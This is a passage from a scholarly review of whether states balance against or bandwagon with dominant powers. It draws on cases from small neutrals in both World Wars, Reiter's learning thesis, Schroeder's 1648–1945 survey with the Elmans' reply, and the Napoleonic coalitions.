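Yugoslavia's prime minister, Dragiša Cvetković, signed the Tripartite Pact on 25 March 1941 with the approval of the regent, Prince Paul. Most of the country's borders were with Axis territory or Axis allies. The government obtained a promise that German troops would not cross Yugoslavia. Two days later, amid popular anger at the pact, Serbian officers overthrew the government. The new ministers tried to reassure Berlin and did not repudiate the pact, but Hitler ordered an invasion on the day of the coup. The danger from Germany had hardly changed between the signing and the coup, so threat alone can't explain the reversal.

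Greece is the clearest example of a small state that balanced before its defeat was certain. It refused Italy's ultimatum on 28 October 1940 and drove the invaders back into Albania. But its prime minister, Ioannis Metaxas, turned down a small British ground force in January 1941 because it might provoke Germany without being able to stop a German attack.

Small states almost never joined forces on their own against a great power, even where they already had a treaty. Greece, Turkey, Romania and Yugoslavia had signed a Balkan Pact in 1934, but Greece's neighbours did not fight beside it. The pact was aimed mainly at Bulgaria, and the Little Entente of Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia was aimed at Hungary. Small states in the region could combine against an enemy of their own size, but neither group became a coalition against Germany or Italy. Farther north, Sweden sent Finland weapons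 and let volunteers fight there, but kept its own army out of the war.

### Changes of side as the war turned

Several of the six survivors adjusted their policy to how the war was going for Germany. In June 1940, as France collapsed, Spain moved from neutrality to "non-belligerency", which openly favoured the Axis. Franco met Hitler that October and asked for French Morocco, food and arms in return for entering the war, but Hitler would not agree to those terms. Spain returned to neutrality in October 1943, after Italy had surrendered.

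Sweden let German soldiers travel across its territory from the summer of 1940 and stopped most of this traffic in August 1943. That October, Portugal let Britain use bases in the Azores. Turkey used an escape clause in its treaty to stay out when Italy attacked France in 1940, and signed a friendship treaty with Germany in June 1941. In 1944 it cut off exports of chrome, a metal used in armour steel, and in February 1945 it declared war on Germany, too late to affect the result.

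Germany's partners changed sides, or tried to, when the Soviet army reached them. King Michael of Romania arrested the country's dictator on 23 August 1944 and turned its army against Germany. Bulgaria and Finland broke with Germany the next month. Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, tried to do the same in October, but German forces removed him.

These shifts fit a wish to join the winning side better than a wish to restore a balance of power, because Germany gained enemies as it grew weaker after 1942. But Romania and Finland had a Soviet army at the border and very little choice, so their decisions are weaker evidence of their preferences than Spain's or Turkey's are.

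### The argument over the 1930s

Walt classed several East European alignments with Germany as bandwagoning, along with the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Hitler. In *Alliances, balance, and stability*, Glenn Snyder concluded that the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support Walt's thesis that balancing is more common than bandwagoning, though he added that this was "hardly a typical decade". Both points are fair. One decade cannot establish a general rate, but this one is among the most important cases for a theory of how states respond to a bid for dominance, because it was the last time before 1945 that a European state came close to dominating the continent.

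Snyder relied on a manuscript by Robert Kaufman, whose title referred to "Alignment Decisions and Non-Decisions" against Nazi Germany. Kaufman published his case in *Security Studies* in 1992, and Walt replied in the same issue. They disagreed about whether slow and partial opposition to Germany supported Walt's theory. Kaufman considered the long delay before Germany's opponents combined a failure of balancing, while Walt argued that states did balance once the danger became clear.

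The timing of the great powers' response partly supports both positions. Britain and France rearmed during the late 1930s and guaranteed Poland, Romania and Greece in the spring of 1939. By then Germany had absorbed Austria and taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry without a war. This sequence is consistent with the claim that threatened great powers eventually balance, but not that they do so in time to deter an aggressor. Walt's position is weaker for small states, because most were still trying to stay neutral after the danger had become clear. Some were buck-passing. *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, a 1990 article by Christensen and Snyder, linked this behaviour to beliefs about whether attack or defence had the advantage.

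In another article in that issue, Eric Labs argued that weak states have better options than bandwagoning, which Walt expected many of them to do. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), their exchange of letters with Schroeder, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman reported that even the smallest states can choose "balancing and fighting" or "balancing and free riding". Greece in 1940 fits the first description, and Belgium, which had a French and British guarantee but no joint military plans, comes close to the second. But calling Belgium a balancer rather than a neutral requires evidence that its government was counting on an Allied defence and contributing to it.

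Schroeder read the same years as evidence against Waltz. In his account, Germany's growing power and political success encouraged states to hide, appease or bandwagon, and some that had joined Germany left it as the war turned. The Elmans accepted this pattern but defended realism. They argued that Schroeder had given no evidence of domestic causes, and that states changed policy "in lockstep with changes in the progress of the war", as they would if they were reacting rationally to outside pressure.

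That reply explains Romania and Hungary well enough, but it explains Belgium in 1936 and the Yugoslav coup less well, because domestic politics helped decide the policy in both cases. In her own 1995 article, Miriam Fendius Elman challenged the standard view that outside pressure explains small states' choices, though her evidence came from the United States before 1900. Neither letter-writer disputed that few of these small states balanced before an enemy attacked them, which is the point that matters most for Waltz's prediction.

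### Reiter's test of threat and experience

If current danger did not make most small states seek allies, something else must explain why some did and others stayed neutral. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Reiter (1994) proposed that governments draw simple lessons from rare, very large events, above all world wars, and repeat what worked. A country that had stayed safely neutral in the last war would choose neutrality again, and one that had suffered as a neutral would look for a great-power ally.

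His sample covered the peacetime choices of small powers after each world war. He took observations at intervals because a government's policy usually changes little from one year to the next, so annual data would count the same choice repeatedly. For each observation, he recorded whether the state preferred neutrality or alliance with a great power. If a state wanted an ally but no great power was willing, he still coded it as preferring alliance. He did not count one-sided promises as alliances, such as the British and French guarantees to Greece and Romania in 1939, because they carry less risk of dragging the small state into a war.

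Reiter counted neutrality as a failure if another state invaded. He judged wartime alliances by comparing the people a country lost with the people it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he admitted was crude. Romania's alliance would look like a success because its population roughly doubled in the settlement, even though it suffered terribly after 1916. He measured threat by military spending, because counts of soldiers are misleading for countries that depend on reserves or militias, and he allowed for geography.

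A state's experience in the previous world war strongly predicted whether it later chose alliance or neutrality. The level of threat had only marginal effects, and greater danger may even have made alliance less likely, the opposite of what Walt predicted. Threat still mattered somewhat, since the model with the threat terms fitted the data significantly better than one containing only the two measures of learning. The claim in the publisher's description of Reiter's later book, *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996), that leaders "ignore the level of international threat" is therefore stronger than the article's statistics justify.

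The first table allows a rough check. The Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and escaped invasion in 1914–1918, and all five were neutral again in 1939. Belgium was invaded and allied with France after the war. Luxembourg was also invaded but did not seek a military alliance between the wars. Belgium's break with France in 1936 is a bigger problem, because its experience of 1914 had not changed. Reiter acknowledged that this case contradicts both versions of his theory and attributed the break mainly to domestic politics.

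The pattern after 1945 is clearer. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO, while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. Reiter explains the difference by what had happened to each country in the war. Sweden is the most informative case of the six because it lay much nearer to the Soviet Union than Belgium did, yet stayed out of alliances until 2024. Other researchers have suggested that small states allied more after 1945 because the distribution of power had changed and the United States now offered protection. Reiter replied that this might explain the general rise in alliances but not why one country joined and its neighbour stayed out.

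His result still rests on two wars. Repeated observations of the same countries add less information than the same number of independent observations would, and the countries that Germany invaded in 1940 were often in exposed positions, which gave them other reasons to want an ally.

### Whether neutrality protected states

Six of the twelve small states that tried to stay out of the war in 1914 remained neutral and uninvaded. Of the twenty that were outside the war in September 1939, six avoided both being invaded and siding with the Axis. Neither figure measures how well neutrality protected these states, because those that escaped invasion might have done so under any policy. Portugal and Ireland, for example, lay at the edge of Europe, and no belligerent needed to cross them to reach its main enemy.

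*Innocent Blood*, Bollt's review of research on small neutrals, follows the political scientist Efraim Karsh in treating location as perhaps the main constraint on a small state's survival. A buffer state, caught between rival great powers, is in the worst position because each rival has a reason to seize it first. Sweden was safer after April 1940 because Germany was the only great power within reach, so it could placate Germany with iron ore and transit rights without provoking a British attack. Switzerland and Spain also gave up much of their impartiality to satisfy German demands, so neutrality in all three cases partly meant making concessions to the strongest power nearby.

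Geography cannot fully explain which states were invaded. Germany spared the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway in the First World War and invaded them in the Second, although their locations and declared policies were the same. What Germany could gain from them had changed. In 1914 it wanted Dutch ports open to carry overseas trade past the British blockade. Bollt also credits the Dutch army of 200,000 men with persuading German planners to drop the Netherlands from their invasion route. By 1940 Germany wanted Dutch airfields, as well as naval bases in Norway and control of the Norwegian coast, along which Swedish ore travelled in winter. It invaded Denmark because the country lay on the route to Norway.

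Belgium provides a similar comparison over a longer period. France and Prussia fought next to it in 1870 and respected its neutrality, while in 1914 Germany marched through it. Bollt attributes the difference to how well the leaders of the large states judged what they stood to lose by invading. Austin, in *Realism, Institutions, and Neutrality*, treats neutrality as a norm that stabilises relations between states. Breaking that norm in 1914 hurt Germany, since it helped to bring Britain into the war, but Belgium still spent four years under occupation.

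To judge the policy fairly, we also need to know what happened to states that chose differently. Czechoslovakia and Poland had great-power allies but had lost their independence by October 1939. Serbia fought in 1914, lost all its territory the next year, and regained it with the Allied victory. Hungary joined the stronger side and gained land for a time, but Germany occupied it in March 1944 to keep it from leaving the war, and the Soviet army fought its way across the country that winter.

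## Schroeder's survey of European diplomacy, 1648–1945

Few small states balanced in the two world wars before an enemy attacked them. But those wars lasted about ten years in all, and Waltz built his structural realism, usually called neo-realism, around great powers, so a defender of the theory could treat the small neutrals as a special case. In "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (*International Security*, 1994), Schroeder surveyed European politics from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the end of the Second World War and concluded that great powers, too, usually met threats in some way other than balancing.

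### How Schroeder ranked the responses

Schroeder read Waltz as predicting that every threatened state will balance. He argued that in each major period most states protected their vital interests by other means if they could. One reason was that most were too weak to fight a great power on equal terms.

Schroeder ranked the responses only roughly. He thought bandwagoning was more common than balancing, particularly among smaller powers. Hiding was common in every period, and transcending was less common than hiding but far from unknown. Balancing was relatively rare and often a last resort. He used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger side for protection or reward, which is close to Schweller's broad sense. His ranking therefore doesn't directly contradict Walt, who found that governments seldom allied with the state they feared.

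Schroeder gave a historian's judgement, based on decades of work on European diplomacy, and illustrated it with episodes he chose himself. He did not list every threatened state, code its response and add up the results, so no one can turn his "rare" into a percentage, and another historian could choose different episodes. But his method can take account of what a government tried before it signed a treaty, which a list of treaties leaves out. Four of his cases give some idea of how far the evidence supports him.

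### Buffers, neutrals and other specialised roles

Waltz argued that self-help makes states alike in function. States cannot count on one another to divide the work, as government departments can, so each tries to do the same essential jobs for itself. Schroeder replied that many states had looked for safety by specialising. Britain could act as "holder of the balance", shifting its support between rival camps, and Russia as a defender of other states. Weaker states more often served as neutrals or buffers.

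Belgium is an example of such a role. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, listed the creation of an independent, neutral Belgium among the successes of European diplomacy after 1815. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, which kept any one of them from controlling an important invasion route. An alliance with France or Prussia would have ended the arrangement. A researcher who codes Belgium as hiding in every crisis between 1839 and 1914 would count one settlement many times and miss that Belgian neutrality helped contain France without a new coalition.

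In their 1995 letter to the journal, the Elmans replied that these roles were compatible with Waltz's theory. They read Waltz as saying that all states have the same basic task, survival, but differ in their capacity for it and may choose different strategies. That is a fair reading, but Schroeder still has a point about how often states balance, because a state that can survive by being useful to its neighbours has less need to balance against them.

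### The German states in 1785

In the 1780s Germany consisted of some three hundred territories, loosely united in the Holy Roman Empire. Austria and Prussia were the only great powers among them. Joseph II, the emperor and ruler of Austria, wanted to acquire Bavaria by giving its ruler the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium. The exchange would have made Austria dominant in southern Germany. The smaller states had reason to fear this, but also to fear Prussia, which had seized Silesia from Austria in 1740.

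Schroeder used the crisis to show that states facing similar threats chose different strategies. For the smaller states, balancing would have meant arming and joining Prussia against Austria. According to the Elmans' summary of his account, some of the smallest states appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own, because they could not stop either great power by force. Schroeder called this strategy transcending. Several princes, including the rulers of Baden and Saxe-Weimar, had discussed a league to protect the Empire's constitution against both Austria and Prussia.

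Frederick the Great of Prussia then took over the idea. In July 1785 Prussia, Hanover and Saxony founded the League of Princes, and more than a dozen other rulers later joined. A researcher could reasonably record this as joint balancing, because the members had combined against Austria. But most of the Empire's territories stayed out, and the exchange was in trouble before the League existed. In January the heir to Bavaria, encouraged by Prussia, had refused his consent, and France, Austria's ally, would not press the plan.

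Frederick wanted to use the League against Austria, while many of the smaller princes wanted it to preserve imperial law. The case is good evidence that states respond to the same threat in several ways, but weaker evidence that balancing was rare, because the best-known response to the crisis was a coalition against the state that caused it.

### The responses to Louis XIV

Louis XIV, who personally governed France from 1661 to 1715, fought four major wars and had the largest army in western Europe. The coalitions against him are a standard example of the balance of power. If his neighbours had balanced against him consistently, they would have allied early and stayed together as long as France threatened them.

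Schroeder found much less resistance than this. He argued that most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713, though several of his examples concern major powers. The Dutch negotiated with France for a share of the Spanish Netherlands, which lay between them. Austria was more interested in taking land from the Ottoman Empire. After the Ottoman siege of Vienna in 1683, Emperor Leopold I accepted a twenty-year truce that let Louis XIV keep Strasbourg, so that Austria could fight in the east. Even Louis's most determined opponent, William III, the Dutch leader who became king of England, agreed with him after 1697 to divide the Spanish empire. The bargain would have helped English trade and enlarged France.

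England had earlier joined Louis outright, when he attacked the Dutch in 1672. But Austria and Spain came to the aid of the Dutch the following year, and larger coalitions fought France in the Nine Years War of 1688–1697 and the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. Schroeder discounted some of this resistance because of its motives. He attributed England's entry into the Nine Years War to domestic politics, since William had just taken the throne from James II. He thought England fought the later war for imperial, colonial and commercial gains. The alliance treaty of 1701 partly supports him, because it let the English and Dutch keep what they conquered in Spain's overseas empire.

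Whatever its motives, England fought the strongest power in Europe alongside that power's other enemies, which is balancing on any definition based on behaviour. The domestic quarrel over the English throne was itself partly a foreign threat, because Louis was sheltering James and had sent troops with him to Ireland. The English government could have wanted colonies and still feared an invasion.

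The long delays, the private bargains and the states that fought for France, such as Bavaria after 1702, are evidence against the idea that states balanced promptly or as a rule. But this is the least favourable of the four cases for Schroeder, because powerful states combined against the same dominant state more than once in a single lifetime.

### Russia after its victory over Sweden

In 1700 Russia, Denmark and Augustus, who ruled both Saxony and Poland, attacked Sweden, which then held much of the Baltic coast. Sweden forced Denmark out of the war that year and Augustus out in 1706. In 1709 Tsar Peter the Great destroyed the main Swedish army at Poltava, in present-day Ukraine, and Russia began to replace Sweden as the region's dominant power.

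Balancing against Russia would have required its neighbours to make peace with Sweden and help it keep its eastern provinces. Instead, Denmark and Augustus went back to war with Sweden within months, and Prussia and Hanover joined them in 1715. Schroeder wrote that the smaller powers bandwagoned with Russia "mainly to get their share of the Swedish empire". Hanover took Bremen and Verden, Prussia took Stettin, and Russia gained Estonia and Livonia.

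The timing makes this strong evidence for Schroeder. When Denmark and Augustus joined Russia in 1700, they could claim to be opposing the strongest state in the Baltic. When they rejoined the alliance after Poltava, they were helping the winner finish off a weakened rival. The Elmans noted that Walt expected weak states to bandwagon with a threatening neighbour. This does not fit Prussia and Hanover well, because they joined for territory, not out of fear of Russia.

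Some states did later balance against Russia. In 1719 Hanover, Austria and Saxony signed a treaty meant to push Russian troops out of Poland. Later that year George I, who was both elector of Hanover and king of Britain, made peace with Sweden and kept his gains. Britain also sent fleets into the Baltic, but Peter kept his conquests. Later in the century, as Schroeder noted in 1986, Austria and France also failed to stop Russia from dominating Poland. A researcher who stopped in 1715 would find almost nothing but bandwagoning, and would miss the several states that by 1721 had gone from helping Russia to opposing it once they had taken their share of Sweden.

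### Britain's predominance in the nineteenth century

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain had the strongest navy, largest overseas empire and most advanced industry in the world. Schroeder called its position "paramountcy". France, Russia and other powers could have balanced against it by combining their fleets or jointly limiting its trade and colonies. They competed with Britain and sometimes came close to war with it, but never formed a general coalition against it.

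The Crimean War of 1853–1856 gave weaker states an opportunity to balance against a stronger one. Britain and Russia, which Schroeder described as the strongest powers in Europe at the time, fought on opposite sides. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister for the last year of the war, wanted a sweeping reduction of Russian territory and power, supposedly to restore the balance in Europe. Britain and France pressed Austria, Prussia and the smaller German states to join them. Of the neutrals, only Sardinia-Piedmont entered the war, for reasons of its own. Austria put diplomatic pressure on Russia without fighting. Most of the neutral states refused to fight Russia, the strongest land power, and they did not help it against Britain, the strongest sea power.

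Schroeder added that Germany did not balance against Britain after 1860 and feared Russia more. This is hard for Waltz to explain if power alone makes a state dangerous, but it fits Walt's theory. Britain had a small army and was separated from the continent by sea, so Germany had little reason to expect a British invasion. The case therefore shows that other states can tolerate a dominant power, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to one that threatens to conquer them.

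An alliance count would also miss some resistance to Britain. France challenged the Royal Navy with armoured warships in the late 1850s, and Germany began building a battle fleet against it in 1898. Both were examples of internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces instead of seeking allies.

In his 1986 article, Schroeder offered another reason why the nineteenth century saw little balancing. He thought the peace settlement of 1815 had replaced the eighteenth-century balance of power with new institutions and practices, although historians commonly describe it as a return to that balance. The great powers did not fight one another for 39 years, and they settled disputes over Greece, Belgium and the Ottoman Empire largely by diplomacy. Two regional wars broke out after the revolutions of 1848, but no international boundary had changed by the time the wars ended.

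If he was right, transcending removed some of the dangers that states might otherwise have balanced against. He claimed only to have made a plausible argument for this, because proving it would have required much longer historical analysis. The peace between the great powers survived the upheavals of 1848, by which time the conservative rulers of 1815 and their outlook were losing influence. This supports his argument over the simpler explanation that those rulers were tired of war.

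### The exchange of 1995

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, then doctoral candidates in political science at Columbia University, wrote to the journal about Schroeder's article. They thought he had given evidence that states do not balance in the aggregate and that balances do not generally form. They called this "a noteworthy and important finding", agreed that it was inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions, and thought the survey's breadth made it a fairer test than any single event. Their agreement is a significant concession from the other side of the argument, but it is not independent confirmation, because they did not check the cases against other histories.

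The Elmans spent most of their letter defending realism as a whole. Schroeder had treated self-help as nearly the same as balancing, so he counted hiding and bandwagoning as alternatives to self-help. The Elmans took self-help to mean only that a state looks after its own security and does not treat the security of others as its own. By that definition, a prince who hides from Prussia is still practising self-help, and so is a king who joins Russia to get a piece of Sweden. They argued that a critic who wanted to damage realism in general would have to show that states failed to respond rationally to outside pressures, or chose policies that left them less secure than the alternatives would have.

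If hiding was rational, realism may still hold, but that doesn't change how often states balanced. A state that hides for good reasons still hasn't balanced, so Schroeder's ranking of strategies by frequency would stand even if every government he studied had acted rationally.

The Elmans came closer to the question of frequency when they defended Waltz. They wrote that he had never predicted that all states would balance every time, since domestic politics can lead any one government to err, and that the presence of several great powers explained the failures to balance before both world wars. But Europe had several great powers throughout the three centuries that Schroeder studied. If their number explains the failures, the theory gives little reason to expect regular balancing at any time in the period, though the Elmans did not draw that conclusion.

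The Elmans also objected that Schroeder had judged Waltz's theory by the motives of statesmen. Waltz treated motives as assumptions and held that a theory should be tested by its predictions. The Elmans compared this to economics, in which a theory of profit-seeking firms can be useful even though some firms do not maximise their profits. If motives are irrelevant, England's wars against Louis XIV count as balancing regardless of what England hoped to gain, and Schroeder's survey contains more balancing than he allowed. The Elmans did not draw this conclusion, and they listed England's entry into the War of the Spanish Succession among his examples of bandwagoning for territorial gain.

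Since no better theory was available, the Elmans preferred to amend Waltz's or limit its scope. One amendment would widen the idea of threat to include a ruler's enemies at home. A ruler who sided with a powerful neighbour to defeat domestic rivals would then count as balancing against those rivals. This would raise the recorded share of balancing without any change in what states did, and make the figure useless for judging whether weaker states oppose a dominant one. Their proposal to look for the conditions under which Waltz's theory holds is more helpful because it leaves the historical record as it is.

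The journal gave Schroeder only four or five double-spaced pages, so he sketched the reply he would have liked to make. He complained that the Elmans had claimed every tenable position for neo-realism, which protected it from historical evidence but made it irrelevant to historical explanation. The Elmans had said that evidence of states valuing the security of others as much as their own would count against their position. Schroeder replied that no state could behave this way and remain a state, so realism could never fail the test. He called the Elmans' broader version of the theory "Not even wrong", a phrase he borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, and wrote that he had attacked Waltz's version because it made definite claims about history that could be false.

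Schroeder's complaint is fair, as Vasquez's similar one was, but it concerns the value of realism and should not change an estimate of how often states balanced. On the historical record, he added only that several historians had written to him about the article and none had criticised his interpretations, though he thought such criticism quite possible. This is weak support, because the historians who wrote to him were not a representative sample, and some wrote mainly to ask why he bothered with this kind of theory.

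He ended by saying that he would not discuss neo-realism again, at least not in that journal. He returned to it in a 2012 book chapter, *Not even for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries*, which begins with a remark attributed to the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann that Waltz's theory was good for the seventeenth century. Judging by the title, Schroeder rejected the theory even for that period, although the first coalitions against Louis XIV formed then.

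## The Napoleonic Wars as a disputed test

Schroeder studied part of the three centuries he surveyed much more closely in *The Transformation of European Politics 1763–1848*, a book he also published in 1994. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, similarly argued that states did not balance against Napoleon until the very end of his rule. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that most of Europe had opposed France whenever it could. They largely agree about who fought whom, but disagree about when to start counting and whether a government that signs an alliance after losing a war has chosen its ally.

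### The coalitions against France

Revolutionary France declared war on Austria in April 1792, and Napoleon took power in 1799. Apart from two short breaks, France was at war with at least one other great power until 1815. The table mainly follows Schneid's *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* (2011), which counts six coalitions and lists the 1815 campaign separately. "Satellites" are states that France set up or that Napoleon gave to his relatives.

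| Coalition | Fought France | Main neutrals | Main allies of France | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–1797 | Austria and Prussia; by 1793 also Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic, Portugal, Naples and Piedmont-Sardinia | Russia, Denmark, Sweden; Prussia from 1795 | Dutch satellite from 1795; Spain from 1796 | Prussia and Spain made peace at Basel in 1795; Napoleon invaded Austria, which made peace in 1797 |
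| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Russia, Austria, the Ottoman Empire, Naples, Portugal | Prussia, Denmark, Sweden | Spain; Dutch, Swiss and Italian satellites | Russia withdrew in 1799; France defeated Austria in 1800; Britain made peace in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Russia, Austria, Sweden, Naples | Prussia, Denmark, Portugal | Spain, Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden; satellites | France won at Ulm and Austerlitz, and Austria made peace |
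| Fourth, 1806–1807 | Prussia, Russia, Britain, Sweden | Austria, Denmark, Portugal | Spain, the Confederation of the Rhine, the Ottoman Empire; satellites | France defeated Prussia at Jena and Russia at Friedland; both made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria and Britain, with Spanish and Portuguese forces | Prussia | Russia, the Confederation of the Rhine, Denmark; satellites | France defeated Austria at Wagram |
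| Sixth, 1813–1814 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Sweden, Spain, Portugal; Austria from August 1813 | Ottoman Empire; Austria until August 1813 | Denmark, the Confederation of the Rhine and satellites, until most changed sides or collapsed | The coalition took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia, the Netherlands and most German states | Sweden | Naples | The coalition won at Waterloo |

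Britain took part in all seven coalitions against France, but Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813. Prussia was absent most often. It made peace at Basel in April 1795, in a treaty that also neutralised northern Germany, and did not fight France again until October 1806.

Other states changed sides. Spain became France's ally in 1796 and its enemy in 1808, when Napoleon put his brother Joseph on the Spanish throne and much of the country revolted. In July 1806 sixteen German states left the Holy Roman Empire and formed the Confederation of the Rhine, which supplied Napoleon with troops. Tsar Alexander I of Russia allied with Napoleon at Tilsit a year later and agreed to support the Continental System, Napoleon's ban on trade with Britain.

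These events give two very different rates of balancing, depending on how we count. Austria, Prussia and Russia could each have joined any of the five coalitions before 1813, and they joined in nine of those fifteen cases, or 60 per cent. But if we check whether each was at war with France on 1 January of every year from 1793 to 1813, they were in about 15 of 63 cases, or roughly a quarter. The higher figure leaves out the years when there was no coalition to join, while the lower one counts a defeated power's years of recovery as a failure to balance.

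### The case that states did not balance

Rosecrance and Lo argued that Napoleon's France was at least as great a threat to the international system as the Soviet Union, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1989 and did not balance against France until 1813. Political scientists often explain such differences by the number of great powers. In a bipolar system, which has two, neither can rely on a third to contain the other. Rosecrance and Lo rejected this explanation because they thought both periods were bipolar in threat but not in power.

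According to Whiteneck's summary, they also argued that France's opponents had far greater resources and that military conditions favoured defence, both of which should have made resistance easier. They explained its absence with a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In their version, the aggressor also offers potential allies rewards for staying out of the coalition and threatens to punish them for joining. Every French victory made the threats more believable. A government might therefore take the reward and stay out, which they thought it would find tolerable.

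This explanation fits Prussia's long neutrality well. But the opponents' greater resources mattered only if they could use them together, which Whiteneck pointed out was hard. The British navy could not stop a French army in Germany, and Russia was at the other end of Europe. The Soviet comparison also has a weakness, because the Soviet Union never invaded a NATO member. No member had to decide what to do after losing a war to it, whereas Austria faced that decision four times between 1797 and 1809 after defeats by France.

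### Whiteneck's reply

Whiteneck objected to starting the count in 1798. He argued that French governments had wanted to dominate the Low Countries and the Rhineland before Napoleon took power, so the wars from 1792 to 1815 were a single struggle. Starting earlier adds the First Coalition, which by March 1793 included almost all of Europe except Russia.

However, that coalition is weak evidence of balancing against a dominant power. France started the war with Austria and then declared war on Britain, Spain and the Dutch. France also did not look dominant then. Schneid puts its army at 220,000 men in 1792, including the National Guard, while Austria could raise 497,000 at full wartime strength and Prussia 195,000. The Third Coalition is better evidence for Whiteneck's argument, because in 1805 Austria and Russia joined Britain against a France that was already the leading power in western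 Europe and had suffered no recent disaster on land.

He also argued that continental states resisted when Britain actively supported them and hid when it did not. British subsidies to its allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, and from 1808 Britain kept an army fighting in Portugal and Spain. His argument helps explain why Austria kept returning to the war, but it explains Prussia less well, since the Third Coalition tried and failed to recruit Prussia in 1805.

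Whiteneck put the argument into a game of his own, with payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France either threatens a continental state or offers it a reward, and the state either joins the coalition or stays out:

| What France does | State's payoff without British leadership | State's payoff with British leadership | France's payoff in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens | 2 if it stays out, 1 if it joins | 1 if it stays out, 4 if it joins | 4 if the state stays out, 2 if it joins |
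| Offers a reward | 3 if it stays out, 4 if it joins | 3 if it stays out, 2 if it joins | 3 if the state stays out, 1 if it joins |

France gets more by threatening than by offering a reward, whatever the state does. A threatened state does best to stay out if Britain is absent and to join if Britain leads, as Whiteneck concluded. But he also wrote that France held the initiative, and the result changes if France moves first and Britain leads. A threat then drives the state into the coalition and gives France a payoff of 2, while a reward keeps the state out and gives France 3. France should therefore offer the reward, and the state should accept it, much as Rosecrance and Lo described. The game clarifies Whiteneck's reasoning, but it is not independent evidence, because he chose the payoffs to fit his account of the history.

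His figures for time spent at war with France also look too high. He gives 22 years for Britain, 13½ for Russia, 13 for Austria and 8 for Prussia. Russia was at war with France for about seven years and Prussia for a little over five, going by the dates of the campaigns.

Even if we accept all of Whiteneck's account, it does not fully support Waltz. Whiteneck thought that states had profited for fifty years from a trading network led by Britain, which by 1786 accounted for 54 per cent of world trade. He concluded that they were bandwagoning with Britain over the long term. A defender of Waltz would count Austria's 1805 alliance with Britain as balancing against the strongest land power, while Whiteneck would also count it as siding with the leading economic and naval power.

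### Whether a forced alliance is a choice

Whiteneck mainly argued that states made terms with France because they had lost, which he did not count as bandwagoning. He listed ten occasions when a state left a British-led coalition, and attributed eight to defeat, invasion or the threat of invasion. He included Prussia's first exit among the eight, dating it to 1793 and attributing it to losses in the Rhineland. Prussia actually made peace in 1795, and Schneid's explanation emphasises the cost of the war, tensions among the allies and Russia's expansion in Poland, which drew Prussia's attention eastward. Prussia still had an army and allies, so its neutrality was largely a choice.

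Russia's agreement at Tilsit is a better example for Whiteneck. Napoleon had just beaten the Russian army at Friedland, and Alexander had no continental ally able to help him, which explains why he stopped fighting. But a government can make peace with a conqueror without becoming its ally, as Austria did after Austerlitz, when it stayed neutral in the next war. Russia instead agreed to an alliance. While allied with France, it took Finland from Sweden, and in 1809 it sent an army into Austrian Poland, though the army did little fighting. Defeat therefore only partly explains why Alexander helped Napoleon.

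The same distinction applies to Spain. French troops had invaded Catalonia before Spain made peace in 1795, and Whiteneck describes Spain's choice as "join or die". In Schneid's account, Spain was neutral when French diplomats persuaded it to become an ally in 1796. Its chief minister, Manuel de Godoy, saw a chance to recover Spanish power overseas at Britain's expense. France and Spain had been allies for most of the century. *Kings, Clients and Satellites in the Napoleonic Imperium* (2008) traces Napoleon's network of allies to older French relationships. Those relationships are another possible explanation for some alliances, besides fear and reward.

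Some states sided with France after several years at peace with it. Bavaria signed an alliance in August 1805, more than three months before Austerlitz, and received the Tyrol and a royal crown for its ruler. It also had reason to fear Austria, which had tried to acquire it in the 1780s and invaded it in September 1805, so in Walt's terms it may have been balancing against Austria. Württemberg had less freedom, because French troops were already in the country when it signed. Prussia, which had not fought France for eleven years, allied with it in February 1806 after seeing Austria lose, and took Hanover as its reward.

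By 1812 Prussia had much less choice. The Treaty of Tilsit had reduced its population from about 8.7 million to 5 million, and French troops held several of its fortresses. Prussia sent soldiers to help Napoleon invade Russia, but refusing might have ended its existence as a state, so its participation is poor evidence that it preferred to side with France.

A forced alliance may still be bandwagoning in Walt's strict sense, since giving in to a threat is the most obvious reason to side with the state that poses it. If we exclude every alliance made under serious pressure, we exclude most of the behaviour the term was meant to describe. A coerced ally can also be useful to the dominant power. Napoleon's invasion force included troops from every part of his empire, as well as from Austria and Prussia. Researchers should therefore count forced alliances when they estimate how much help a dominant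 power will get, but not when they study what weaker states prefer.

Researchers should apply the same rule to forced resistance as to forced alliances. Britain and the Dutch fought in 1793 after France declared war on them, and Spain in 1808 and Russia in 1812 fought after France had sent in its armies. Excluding the forced cases still leaves some states that chose to resist France and others that chose not to. Russia in 1798 and Austria in 1805 and 1809 went to war when they could have stayed at peace. Prussia chose neutrality in 1795 and 1805, and Spain in 1796 and Bavaria in 1805 chose to side with France. These cases are enough to reject both the claim that nobody balanced before 1813 and the claim that only French force prevented a general coalition.

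### The timing of the coalition of 1813

Rosecrance and Lo can agree with Whiteneck that the coalition that finally defeated Napoleon formed after he had lost most of his army in Russia. He had invaded in June 1812 with roughly half a million men. Austria and Prussia were then his allies, and his main opponents were Russia, Britain and the Spanish and Portuguese forces fighting beside the British. Schneid writes that the defeat offered the first opportunity in years for a new coalition. Prussia allied with Russia in February 1813, and Austria declared war on France that August.

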